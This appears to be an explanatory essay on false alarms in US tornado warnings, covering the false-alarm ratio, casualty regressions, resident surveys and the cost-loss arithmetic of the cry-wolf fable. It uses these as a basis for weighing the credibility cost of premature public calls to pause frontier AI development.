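# False alarms and the credibility of warnings, from tornado warnings to calls for an AI pause

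## Warnings, false alarms and when it pays to act

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen in the stated place and time. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and researchers have asked whether this makes people slower to take shelter and so increases deaths.

Critics similarly worry that a call to pause AI weakens the next one if it looks premature. A pause call is a public demand that developers halt or slow work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, whether or not any developer obeys. Tornado warnings are a useful place to start in working out what harm a premature call does beyond any losses from the pause itself, because forecasters publish their errors every year and economists have put prices on some of them.

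### Four outcomes and two ratios

Checking warnings against what happened gives four possible outcomes, which *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) sets out in a two-by-two table. The counts in brackets come from 1884, when Sergeant John Finley began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for eighteen regions east of the Rocky Mountains.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
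|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit (28) | False alarm (72) |
| **No warning** | Missed event (23) | All clear (2,680) |

Forecasters mostly judge themselves by two numbers from this table. The false-alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of warnings that came to nothing:

FAR = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 72 / 100 = 0.72

The probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that had a warning:

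Probability of detection = hits / (hits + missed events) = 28 / 51 = 0.55

Neither detecting most tornadoes nor raising few false alarms means much alone. A forecaster who warned every region every day would detect every tornado, and one who waited until the funnel was visible would rarely raise a false alarm.

Neither formula includes Finley's 2,680 all clears. They do count in the false-alarm *rate*, which is easily confused with the false-alarm ratio. The rate is the share of quiet occasions on which the forecaster wrongly warned, which for Finley was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6 percent. The same 72 mistakes therefore look much less serious as a rate than as a ratio. When an event is rare, all clears far outnumber everything else and make any score that includes them look better. According to the guide to checking forecasts from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR),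 Finley claimed an accuracy above 95 percent, and a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2 percent.

Professionals also confuse the two terms. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) used "false alarm rate" for 0.76, the national false alarm ratio for tornado warnings in 2003, and a corrigendum titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?" followed in 2009. The ratio is the number that matters for the cry-wolf problem, because people remember the sirens but don't keep track of afternoons when no siren sounded and no tornado came.

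### How forecasters issue and check a tornado warning

In the United States, the National Weather Service issues tornado warnings through 122 local forecast offices. Forecasters weigh radar data, reports from the ground, knowledge of how storms develop and even, according to Trainor and colleagues, "gut or instinct". If a tornado seems imminent or has already formed, the office issues a warning that names an area and a period of time and advises people what to do. The warning does not give a probability. Broadcasters, outdoor sirens, phones and neighbors pass it on. Official advice is to take shelter immediately where you are, or to go somewhere sturdier if you are in a car or a mobile home.

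Until October 2007, a tornado warning covered whole counties. Since then, forecasters have drawn a smaller area around the storm's likely track. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the Commerce Department's inspector general, describes the change.

Afterwards the Weather Service compares each warning with reports from volunteer and professional spotters and with surveys of storm damage, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, published by its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A warning counts as verified if a tornado touched down inside the area while the warning was in force. Otherwise it counts as false, even if a tornado passed just outside the line. Presumably a warning also counts as false if its tornado did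 no damage and nobody saw it. The official detection figures use a more detailed method than the textbook formula. Since fiscal 2008 the Weather Service has divided each tornado's track into one-minute segments, calculated the share covered by a valid warning, and averaged that share over all tornadoes.

Trainor and colleagues note that no official or informal mechanism exists for telling people that a warning was false or why, so they form their own impression from the weather at their home.

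The "three in four" figure fits the false-alarm ratios of 76, 74 and 77 percent that the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* lists for fiscal 2003 to 2005. A decade later, Trainor and colleagues gave 74 percent for the previous five years. The figure has probably come down a little since. The current official goal is 71 percent or lower, and *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, an economic study of warnings by Ugarov (2023), uses 70 percent.

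A false-alarm goal of 71 percent reflects a trade-off with missed tornadoes. Every forecaster has a warning threshold, the probability of a tornado above which they issue a warning. A lower threshold catches more tornadoes but also produces more false alarms. NOAA cited this trade-off to explain why it missed its false-alarm target in fiscal 2005. It added that emergency managers and media had called a higher ratio "tolerable" in surveys if it brought longer lead times and better accuracy.

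Forecasters later seem to have moved the other way. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, false alarms became slightly less common, while more tornadoes arrived with no warning. According to a figure Ugarov quotes, the detection rate fell from 0.7 in 2011 to 0.5 in 2016. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research consistent with forecasters having raised their threshold for issuing warnings to avoid false alarms. On the official scorecard, forecasters met the false-alarm goal in nine of twelve years since fiscal 2011 but consistently missed the detection goal.

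### What a false alarm costs

A false tornado warning mostly wastes people's time. They stop working or get out of bed and sit in the basement until the warning ends. Warnings lasted 37.5 minutes on average in 2015. Ugarov cites an estimate by the economists Simmons and Sutter that sheltering costs Americans $1.3–2.6 billion a year, out of $3–4 billion in tornado costs that no one is billed for. The sheltering estimate covers true warnings as well as false ones. If the false alarms' share is proportional to their number, they account for roughly $1–2 billion of it.

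True warnings waste a lot of time too. The average warning in Ugarov's calculation covers 275 square miles, and the average tornado damages about 0.3 square miles, roughly one nine-hundredth of the warned area. Nearly everyone who takes shelter during a true warning therefore finds their home undamaged.

Ugarov's own estimate of the cost of sheltering is $157 million a year, far lower than the one he cites. He multiplies 2,063 warnings a year by 275 square miles per warning and 119 people per square mile, which comes to about 67 million warnings received, counting a person once for each warning. He values an hour of sheltering at $9.80, a third of the average wage, because much of the time lost is leisure or belongs to people without jobs. He also assumes that people who only check a phone or the television lose nothing. When he instead infers the value of people's time from their answers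 about how likely a tornado must be before they would take cover, he gets $112 million, or $30 million at the low end.

That is a gap of about ten times or more, and it probably comes from the number of hours counted, not the value placed on each hour. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values an hour at about $11, close to Ugarov's figure. It estimates that switching from county to storm-based warnings saves over 160 million person-hours a year if everyone under a warning is counted, but 66 million if only those who shelter are counted. An estimate that assumes more people obey, or that warnings cover larger areas, will be much higher.

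Whether warnings are worth issuing depends partly on the cost of sheltering. Ugarov estimates that warnings prevent about 19 deaths and 369 injuries a year, which he values at $252 million using $11.13 million per statistical life. After he subtracts the cost of sheltering, a net benefit of $96–140 million remains. With Simmons and Sutter's billion-dollar estimate of that cost, warnings would cost more than they save. But combining the two studies' figures isn't quite fair, because Simmons and Sutter also work with much larger benefits. They find that tornadoes now cost society about $6 billion a year less than they would at the death rates of 1925, though better buildings and medicine must explain part of that.

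### The shepherd's arithmetic

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calculates how likely a disaster must be before a warning is worth issuing. Its example is Aesop's shepherd boy, who raises false alarms until the villagers stop coming, and then loses the flock.

Let C be the cost to the villagers of running up the hill, which they pay whether or not they find a wolf. Let L be the loss if a wolf comes and they have stayed at home. The boy thinks there is a wolf with probability p. If he keeps quiet, the village can expect to lose p × L. If he cries out and they come, it loses C. Crying out is therefore cheaper whenever C is less than p × L, which is the same as

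p > C / L

The fraction on the right is the cost–loss ratio, and in this simple case it is also the best warning threshold. Using modern prices, Roulston and Smith set C at $60, for six villagers working an hour at $10 each, and L at $600, for three sheep at $200 each. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is more than 10 percent.

Ten cries, each with exactly a 10 percent chance of a wolf, cost the village $600 in lost work and save an average of $600 in sheep, so the village breaks even with nine false alarms out of ten. At the tornado forecasters' ratio of three false alarms in four, four cries cost $240 and save $600. Roulston and Smith read the fable as showing that the villagers would not tolerate a false alarm rate of even about 67 percent. They suggest that the boy's real mistake may have been to overestimate how rational his neighbors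 were.

The 90 percent is a maximum, which the boy reaches only if every cry comes at the minimum probability of 10 percent. Some days he will be nearly sure. If his probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between zero and one, Roulston and Smith's formula for the share of false alarms, (1 − threshold) / 2, gives 45 percent. The threshold therefore cannot be inferred from the false-alarm ratio alone, and a ratio of 0.75 does not prove that a forecaster is careless. Whether that ratio is reasonable depends on the burden of sheltering and the losses it prevents.

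The threshold for acting also depends on each household's costs and losses. Ugarov, using Simmons and Sutter's numbers, puts the chance of dying when a tornado strikes one's home at about 0.85 percent in a mobile home and 0.09 percent in a permanent house. The loss that a warning might prevent is roughly ten times greater for the household in the mobile home, so it should act on much weaker evidence, even allowing for the greater trouble of leaving for a sturdier building. A yes-or-no warning gives both households the same threshold, which is one reason Roulston and Smith want forecasters to publish probabilities and let people decide for themselves.

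The rule also assumes two other things, the first being that everyone obeys. If some people don't, the break-even point still stays at C/L, as long as disobedience is steady. For example, if the villagers answer a random half of the boy's cries, his average cry costs half as much and saves half as much. His warnings are worth less to the village, but he has no reason to give fewer of them.

The other condition is that today's false alarm does not change tomorrow's response, which fails in the fable. If each false cry makes the villagers a little less likely to come next time, it costs more than $60, and the extra cost stays hidden until a real wolf arrives. When Roulston and Smith add this effect to their model, the best threshold rises above C/L. Casualty studies and surveys do not all agree on whether Americans respond less to tornado warnings after false ones.

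The two kinds of loss need separate names when the warning is a call to pause AI. The pause cost is what people lose by actually pausing, such as useful products and research that arrive later. It corresponds to the villagers' $60 and arises only if developers heed the call. The credibility cost is the expected harm from a weaker response to later true warnings, not the caller's embarrassment. It can arise even if every developer ignores the call, because the people who heard it may still remember it as wrong. Someone who decides whether to call for a pause by comparing p with C/L is using the pause cost as C and, perhaps without noticing, treating the credibility cost as zero.

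## Do more people die in tornadoes where false alarms are common?

More people probably do die in tornadoes where false alarms are common. Among otherwise similar US tornadoes, deaths were roughly 10 percent higher where the false-alarm ratio was about 12 percentage points higher. The study used records of deaths and injuries and had no data on who took shelter. The researchers infer that earlier false alarms kept people from responding, but other differences between places could explain part of the gap.

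In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms reduce people's response to later warnings. Most earlier researchers who looked for this effect had not found it.

### Giving each tornado a history of false alarms

Because a false alarm causes no casualties on the day, Simmons and Sutter looked at real tornadoes and how common false alarms had been before each one. *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010) describes the method in most detail. For each US tornado from 1986 to 2004, they calculated the share of tornado warnings in the same state over the previous twelve months that had been false. They excluded tornadoes in states that had gone a year without a warning, because those states had no ratio. That left 20,605 tornadoes, with any that crossed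 a state line counted once in each state.

They then ran a regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome changes with one variable while the others stay fixed. In simplified form:

ln(expected deaths) = b × FAR + terms for everything else

Because the left side is a logarithm, raising the ratio by d multiplies expected deaths by e^(b × d). Sutter and Simmons estimated b at 0.784 for deaths. The ratio's standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, was 0.117, or 11.7 percentage points. Raising the ratio by that much multiplies expected deaths by e^(0.784 × 0.117), or 1.096, an increase of about 10 percent. For injuries, they estimated b at 0.702, so the same rise in the ratio increases expected injuries by about 9 percent.

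The "everything else" matters a great deal, because tornadoes differ enormously. On the Fujita scale, which rates tornadoes by damage from F0 to F5, an F5 can be expected to kill about 27,000 times as many people as an F0 that is alike in other respects. Sutter and Simmons therefore included:

- the tornado's rating, path length, time of day, month and year, and whether it came at a weekend
- the population density of the counties it hit, and their shares of mobile homes and rural residents
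- income, poverty, schooling, age, sex, race and commuting times in those counties
- whether the tornado had a warning, and how many minutes ahead

The range in the 2009 paper is wider and higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. Simmons and Sutter also estimated that the decline in the national ratio over the period had cut deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

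The 11.7-point standard deviation is for the 2010 chapter's statewide measure, but the 2009 paper's seems to be similar. If it was about 12 points, the 4 to 11 percent figure implies that the national false alarm ratio fell by four or five points. The ratio did fall by about that much, from 79 percent before the Weather Service installed Doppler radar in the 1990s to 74.4 percent in 2004.

The effect on the number of deaths is modest. Tornadoes killed about 59 Americans a year between 1996 and 2006. If the false alarm ratio rose by 11.7 percentage points everywhere, the 2010 estimate implies about six more deaths a year, and the 2009 range implies 7 to 17.

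### Why the estimates differ

Trainor and colleagues cite a still larger increase in casualties, 29 to 40 percent, from a 2006 paper by the same two economists. They link it to "high" false alarm ratios in a region but don't say how high, so the figure can't be compared with the others.

The range in the 2009 paper comes at least partly from different ways of measuring the ratio. Simmons and Sutter calculated it for local forecast office areas, television markets and whole states, over periods of one and two years. *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, Simmons's slides for the pair's 2010 book, repeats the 10 and 9 percent figures and reports that all six definitions they had tried gave a statistically significant increase. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of definition, but it adds little other support, since all six use the same deaths.

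The 2010 estimates are probably lower because the economists added control variables. They had earlier found, to their surprise, that tornadoes killed more people in richer counties, but this result weakened and was no longer significant once they controlled for the rural share of the population and some other variables. If the new variables also shrank the false-alarm effect, then the earlier estimates partly reflected other differences between counties, and the 10 percent estimate may too.

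Even taken at face value, the 10 percent is imprecise. The standard error on the 0.784 is 0.353, so the 95 percent interval is roughly 1 to 19 percent more deaths per standard deviation. For injuries, the interval is about 2 to 15 percent.

A second team, Cho and Kurdzo (2019), has since found much the same thing in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*. They estimated how casualties depend on warnings in order to put a dollar value on better radar coverage, using tornadoes from 1998 to 2017 and counting deaths and injuries together. Their coefficient on the false-alarm ratio was 0.579, so a ratio 11.7 points higher corresponds to 7 percent more casualties. With only the storm-based warnings issued since October 2007, the coefficient was 0.622, which corresponds to between 7 and 8 percent more.

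| Study | Tornadoes | Where and when the ratio applies | More deaths | More injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* | 1986–2004 | Several areas and periods | 12–29% | 14–32% |
| Sutter and Simmons | 1986–2004 | State, previous 12 months | 10% | 9% |
| Cho and Kurdzo | 1998–2017 | Tornado's path, whole era | 7% (deaths and injuries together) | |

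The agreement between the two studies is some evidence, but their data sets share seven years of tornadoes. Cho and Kurdzo also controlled for much less than the other study did. They accounted for the number of people in the path, the storm's energy, the share living in mobile homes and whether there was a warning, but not, for example, time of day.

They also average their ratio separately over two periods, before and after the change of October 2007. So the figure for a tornado in 2009 includes false alarms from 2015, which can't have discouraged anyone from sheltering in 2009. They attribute their result to the cry-wolf effect, but their ratio is closer to a measure of a lasting characteristic of the place than of anything its residents remembered.

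### What else is different about those places

In a 2011 climatology of false alarms in tornado warnings from 2000 to 2004, Brotzge, Erickson and Brooks linked the false-alarm ratio to county size, distance from the nearest radar, population density and whether a storm comes at an off-peak time for tornadoes. Any of these might also affect how many people die.

Sutter and Simmons's regressions deal with two of the four. They include population density, and their variables for time of day and month should capture most of what is different about off-peak storms. The timing variables matter because off-peak tornadoes are deadlier. A tornado between midnight and 6 a.m. kills nearly two and a half times as many people as a similar one in the early afternoon, and one in February kills 14 times as many as one in July.

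The analysis leaves out county size. When warnings covered whole counties, a tornado anywhere in the county made the warning correct, so forecasters should have found it easier to avoid false alarms in large counties. But a warning for a large county also gave each household less information about its own danger. If that led to more deaths, leaving out county size would hide some of the cry-wolf effect.

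Distance from the radar is missing too, and the direction of its effect on the result is harder to predict. Brotzge and colleagues found that the false alarm ratio was roughly constant up to about 150 kilometers from the radar and lower beyond that. Cho and Kurdzo, using later data and a different measure of coverage, found the opposite, with ratios of about 67 percent near a radar and 76 percent where radar coverage was coarsest. They suggest that forecasters with poor coverage may be reluctant to warn.

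A more serious gap, I think most statisticians would agree, is that the published regressions include no variable for the state itself.

Medical care, building customs, terrain and the trees that can hide an approaching funnel all vary from state to state. If a state with many false alarms is deadlier for one of these reasons, the difference will look like an effect of false alarms in the regression. Comparing each state with itself over time would remove the problem.

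The same feature makes the results look more certain than they are. Tornadoes in one state in one season share almost the same false-alarm history, so 20,605 tornadoes amount to far fewer independent comparisons. The chapter's appendix mentions no adjustment for this. An adjustment could make the result for deaths statistically insignificant, because the lower end of its interval is only 1 percent.

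A state may also have a low false-alarm ratio either because it had few false alarms or because it had many tornadoes that had been warned of. People who saw a neighboring town destroyed last spring may well go to the basement this spring, however many false alarms they have sat through. The regressions would show fewer deaths after a low ratio in either case.

The deaths are concentrated in a few storms. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 of those accounted for half of all deaths. A few storms can therefore produce strange results, such as the finding in the same regressions that tornadoes with 16 to 20 minutes' warning killed over 50 percent more people than similar tornadoes with no warning. Sutter and Simmons don't believe that early warnings cause deaths. They point to storms like the one that struck Saragosa, Texas, in 1987, which killed 30 people after 22 minutes' notice.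 Many residents were watching Spanish-language channels that never broadcast the warning.

Nearly 2,000 tornadoes injured someone, so injuries are a useful check. The odd lead-time result disappears for injuries, while the false-alarm effect stays about the same size. The false-alarm effect is therefore unlikely to be a chance result of a few deadly storms, but it could still reflect differences between states.

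### Fewer false alarms or fewer missed tornadoes

Suppose the effect is real. Fewer false alarms still come at the price of more missed tornadoes, and of shorter notice for others.

Sutter and Simmons found about half as many deaths when people had 6 to 10 minutes' notice of a tornado as when they had no warning, and 31 percent fewer when they had 11 to 15 minutes. They found no further benefit beyond 15 minutes. Black and Ashley (2011) report one possible explanation, that people decide a warning was false when no tornado comes soon after it.

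The 2009 paper concludes that false alarms and lead time have effects of about equal size on casualties. If so, forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse, and would need better radar or better science.

After the spring of 2011, forecasters in effect gave up some detection for fewer false alarms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) tracks warnings from 1986 to 2016 and shows an abrupt break in 2012. The share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown rose from about a quarter in the late 1980s to 70 percent in 2011, then fell to 47 percent by 2014. Average notice, for tornadoes that had any, fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6.

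To explain the break, Brooks and Correia separate the warning threshold from skill, which is how well the evidence distinguishes storms that will produce a tornado from storms that won't. False alarms became rarer and missed tornadoes more common, as a higher threshold would produce. A loss of skill would have made both errors more common. The tornadoes had similar strengths and durations before and after the break. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms, showed little or no change in 2012.

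Part of the change came about because forecasters began issuing most warnings for about 30 minutes instead of 45, and a tornado is less likely to occur during a shorter warning.

Brooks and Correia also calculated that, near the ratios of 2008 to 2011, lowering the false-alarm ratio by one percentage point should lower the detection rate by about two. The effect on casualties can be estimated from Cho and Kurdzo's model, in which a warning cuts a tornado's casualties by 55 percent. If the false-alarm ratio falls by five points and detection drops from 70 to 60 percent, the missed tornadoes add about 9 percent to casualties and people's better response to warnings removes about 3 percent, so casualties rise overall.

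That rough sum is too pessimistic because it treats all missed tornadoes alike. Most of the extra misses after 2012 were weak tornadoes, rated EF0 or EF1 on the updated Fujita scale, and these seldom kill. Between 1998 and 2017, forecasters warned of 95 percent of EF3 tornadoes, 98 percent of EF4s and all 19 EF5s. Still, tornadoes below F4 caused 57 percent of the deaths in Sutter and Simmons's data, so missing the weaker ones can still lead to deaths. Whether the 2012 change saved lives on balance is unknown. Simmons saw merit in it, he told The Christian Science Monitor for its 2017 article *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

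At least one office seems to have avoided the trade-off. According to the National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011*, the office in Birmingham, Alabama, cut its false alarm ratio from 83.0 to 58.3 percent while detection stayed at 70.6 percent and average notice shrank by nine seconds. But an office that starts at 83 percent has more room to improve than most, and offices with worse results would have had less reason to publish them.

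*Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (2025) gives the latest national false-alarm ratio, 69 percent. The ratio was 74.4 percent in 2004, and on the 2010 estimate, a drop of that size would prevent two or three deaths a year. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service had also consistently missed its goal for lead time.

The tornado emergency, a rare and more urgent form of warning, is an extreme case of the trade-off. Forecasters issue one only when they have confirmation of a tornado and expect catastrophic damage. Only three emergencies, or 3 percent, have been false alarms, all for the same Arkansas storm in April 2022. But emergencies covered only 23 percent of tornadoes rated EF3 or higher.

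### Joplin, 2011

On May 22, 2011, an EF5 tornado killed 159 people in Joplin, Missouri, and injured more than a thousand, even though forecasters had issued several early warnings. Interviews with residents afterwards seemed to explain the toll. According to findings reproduced on the weather blog of an Arkansas television station (KATV, 2012), many of those interviewed had become "desensitized or complacent" about sirens because they heard them so often. Some said that the sirens "go off for dark clouds".

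This is the best-known American example of the cry-wolf effect, told in people's own words. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the interviewers could speak only to survivors and could not compare the town with a similar one where sirens sounded less often. People also look for a second sign of danger before they act, even when they trust the first. One woman at dinner received a text message about the tornado, but she and her family took shelter in the restaurant only after she also received a phone call.

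Sutter and Simmons's estimate suggests that false alarms account for a small part of the deaths in Joplin. If Missouri's false alarm ratio had been ten percentage points lower in the year before the tornado, their coefficient implies 7 or 8 percent fewer deaths, or about 12 of the 159. Most of the deaths have a simpler explanation, which is that the strongest kind of tornado hit a city. Nine of the ten F5 tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed someone. The Joplin tornado also came on a Sunday, and weekend tornadoes in that period killed about 40 percent more people than weekday ones.

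Joplin nevertheless changed forecasting. Brooks and Correia link the higher warning threshold of 2012 to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially Joplin's. But the Joplin tornado had been warned of, so fewer false alarms could have helped there only by making people readier to respond. Even that is uncertain, because local officials usually decide when to sound the sirens, and some towns use them for high winds as well as tornadoes. Residents who judge by the sirens may therefore perceive a very different false-alarm ratio from the one the Weather Service publishes.

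## How people say they respond after tornado false alarms

Death records do not show who took shelter, so other researchers have asked people what they did. In telephone interviews with 804 people soon after severe storms, those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have sheltered. But in online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states, a county's false-alarm ratio made no detectable difference. Both teams found that people have almost no idea how often the warnings in their area are false.

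### Interviews after 17 storms

Trainor and colleagues ran the telephone interviews between 2008 and 2010. They looked for counties where forecasters had just issued a tornado warning or a tornado had touched down, called random landline numbers there, and finished within a month of the event so that people would still remember the day. Fourteen of the 17 events were confirmed tornadoes, one of which hit the Bronx without a warning. Two were false alarms, and assessments of the remaining one conflicted.

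The interviewers asked whether people had done anything to protect themselves and, if so, what. The team then looked up each county's official false-alarm ratio, averaged over the three years ending with the year of the event. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of acting (the chance that a person acts divided by the chance that they don't) varied with that ratio. They also accounted for age, sex, race, children at home, family emergency plans, past tornadoes, trust in local forecasters and how people defined a false alarm.

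The coefficient on the county's false alarm ratio was −0.020 per percentage point, so a ratio ten points higher multiplies the odds of taking any action by e^(−0.020 × 10), or about 0.82. If half the people in one county act, about 45 percent would act in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher.

The drop was steeper for sheltering. The coefficient for sheltering rather than doing nothing was −0.049, so a ten-point increase multiplies the odds of sheltering by about 0.61. If the two responses were otherwise equally common, the share who shelter would fall from 50 to 38 percent. People in counties with more false alarms were also less likely to look for more information or protect their property.

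A drop that large would fit the casualty estimates. In Sutter and Simmons's 2010 estimates, a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher goes with about 8 percent more deaths. If taking shelter halves a person's risk of dying, which is not an unreasonable assumption, a fall in sheltering from 50 to 38 percent would produce that increase.

Other things about a household mattered more than the false-alarm ratio. The odds of acting were less than half as high for people without a family emergency plan as for people with one. The false-alarm ratio would have to be about 38 points higher to make the same difference.

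### What 17 storms can show about counties

Trainor and colleagues call their result the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the false-alarm ratio and protective behavior, but they urge caution. Only 11 percent of the numbers they called produced an interview, partly because they tried each number at most four times. Two-thirds of the people they reached were women, and 31 percent were over 65, compared with 13 percent of the local population. These imbalances would do little harm to a comparison between counties if they were the same everywhere, but they may not have been, because the share of eligible households that agreed to talk ranged from 8 percent in the Bronx to 61 percent in Caddo County, Oklahoma.

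The small number of places is a bigger problem. Everyone in a county has the same false-alarm ratio, so the study compares only 17 ratios, six of them from Oklahoma, no matter how many people it surveyed by phone. People in the same county also went through the same storm. Riley County, Kansas, had an EF4 tornado and Lancaster County, South Carolina, had two EF0s, but the regression doesn't account for the storm's strength or the time of day. If the counties with many false alarms happened to get weaker storms, their residents had less reason to shelter, whatever they thought of the warnings.

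A rough correction shows how much this could matter. The fit statistics in the paper imply that the regression for any action used only about 370 of the 804 people, or 22 per event. When people come in groups, the variance of an estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in their behavior that lies between groups. The value of ρ here is a guess, but 0.1 seems modest for storms as different as these. The variance then roughly triples, and the standard error on the −0.020 rises from 0.007 to about 0.012. The result for any action is no longer statistically significant. The result for sheltering survives, though with much less room to spare.

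### What people mean by a false alarm

The official false alarm ratio is a poor guide to how common people think false alarms are. When interviewers asked how frequent false alarms were in the area, on a scale from 1 to 10, 64.8 percent of people answered 1 or 2, although most areas had an official ratio above 50 percent. People in counties with higher ratios gave only very slightly higher answers, and the difference was no longer significant once Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors. People's answers also did not predict whether they had acted.

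Part of the gap may come from the term itself. The interviewers also asked people to describe a false alarm, and the team sorted the answers:

| What a false alarm is, in respondents' words | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen | 41.1% |
| A warning without good cause | 35.2% |
| Didn't know, or gave no meaningful answer | 8.5% |
| A test or a malfunction, such as a siren going off by accident | 6.8% |
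| Something that didn't happen, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

The Weather Service treats the top two rows the same, but many of the people interviewed would not. One person in the first group said "Weathermen aren't perfect", while someone in the second described a false alarm as "they lied to us". People who reserve the term for needless or dishonest warnings can truthfully report no false alarms after a dozen warnings with no tornado.

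However, people's definitions of a false alarm did not predict whether they took shelter. People who thought of false alarms as unjustified reported having more of them in the simple correlations but fewer in the regression, which Trainor and colleagues found hard to interpret.

The link with trust was clearer. People with more trust in their local forecasters reported fewer false alarms, though the data cannot show whether trust makes people more forgiving or false alarms make them less trusting. The timing of the interviews may also have lowered the number reported, because most followed a real tornado, when people had just seen why warnings are needed.

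### Trust as the missing link

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey to ask people how accurate they thought tornado warnings were, how much they trusted the National Weather Service, and what they would do in response to a hypothetical warning. An earlier conference abstract with the same title (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013) describes a September 2012 internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, which the researchers matched with the Weather Service's records.

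They found that people tended to think the Weather Service made more errors in places where it had made more. People who thought so trusted it less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. Actual experience only partly explained people's impressions, which also varied with their knowledge and background.

This cry-wolf effect works through conscious judgment, so it is easy to understand. But the evidence for each link compares different people at one moment, and the evidence for the last link is what people say they would do. The effect also weakens with each link, because in a simple chain the correlation between the two ends is roughly the product of the correlations along the way. In Trainor and colleagues' data, the correlation is 0.075 between the official false alarm ratio and the perceived one, −0.168 between the perceived ratio and trust, and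 0.021 between trust and sheltering. Their product is practically zero, while the direct correlation between the official ratio and sheltering is −0.196. So trust can't explain the result from the telephone interviews, although the interviewers asked about local weather providers and not about the Weather Service itself.

Ripberger and colleagues also found that missed tornadoes reduce trust, as false alarms do. A forecaster who withholds doubtful warnings to protect trust may therefore still lose it by missing a tornado.

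On August 7, 2023, an EF2 tornado struck an apartment complex in Knox County, Tennessee, with no tornado warning in force. It displaced about 400 people but injured nobody. A tornado watch, which means only that conditions could produce a tornado, had been in effect for three hours. Forecasters had also issued several severe thunderstorm warnings and at one point added a "tornado possible" label.

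Ellis, Corey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 287 residents within six weeks for *Tornadoes Without Warning*. Of those who received the watch and gave an opinion, 82 percent had thought a tornado unlikely, as had 87 percent of those who received a thunderstorm warning. People who expected a tornado took more precautions. After the watch, those who thought one somewhat likely took an average of 1.7 precautions, compared with 1.0 for those who thought one extremely unlikely. The share who took any precaution at all did not differ significantly.

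The team recruited through Facebook and flyers, and 85 percent of the sample were women, so the percentages are approximate. They are still lopsided enough to suggest that milder alerts don't substitute for a tornado warning. The results cover only that day, so they don't show whether the miss made people trust the next forecast less.

### A larger survey with the opposite answer

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) looked for the effect in the Southeast, where tornadoes kill the most Americans. In the summer of 2016, a survey company ran four online surveys for them, covering about 4,160 adults in twelve states. Two of the surveys were for people in mobile homes. The researchers pooled the surveys into two pairs and used zip codes to match people with five years of warnings in their county.

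The average respondent lived in a county where about 87 percent of tornado warnings had been false. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 on average. The correlation between the county's actual false alarm rate and the respondent's rating was close to zero, at 0.013 in one pair of surveys and 0.009 in the other.

The official ratio also did not predict whether people had acted in a past tornado, for example by going to a safe place or collecting supplies. The table shows the coefficients from both studies converted to the same units, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

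| Study | Ratio used | What people did | Odds for a ratio ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Official | Any action | 0.82 (0.71–0.94) |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official | Sheltered, not nothing | 0.61 (0.48–0.78) |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | Official | Any physical action | 1.06 (0.97–1.15) |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | Official | Any physical action | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
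| Lim and colleagues, both pairs | Perceived | Any physical action | 1.08 (1.04–1.13) |

The result isn't non-significant just because the study was too small, since both intervals for the official ratio exclude a figure as low as 0.82. Lim and colleagues also had many more counties to compare and, unlike the casualty studies, included the respondent's state in the regression.

But their measure of behavior is weaker. Respondents described what they had done in some past tornado, perhaps years before, and collecting supplies counted as much as running to the basement. Memory errors make any real effect look smaller. About 30 percent of respondents also lived in counties where every warning had been false, so the false alarm ratio there was already at its maximum, which limits what the survey can show about the ratio's effect.

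Oddly, the bottom row shows that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. People who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and act more often, so this result is not good evidence that false alarms teach people to take shelter. People who thought alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted, and by a wider margin. These two perceptions should be near opposites, but they were almost unrelated across respondents, so many people may not have been estimating a ratio at all.

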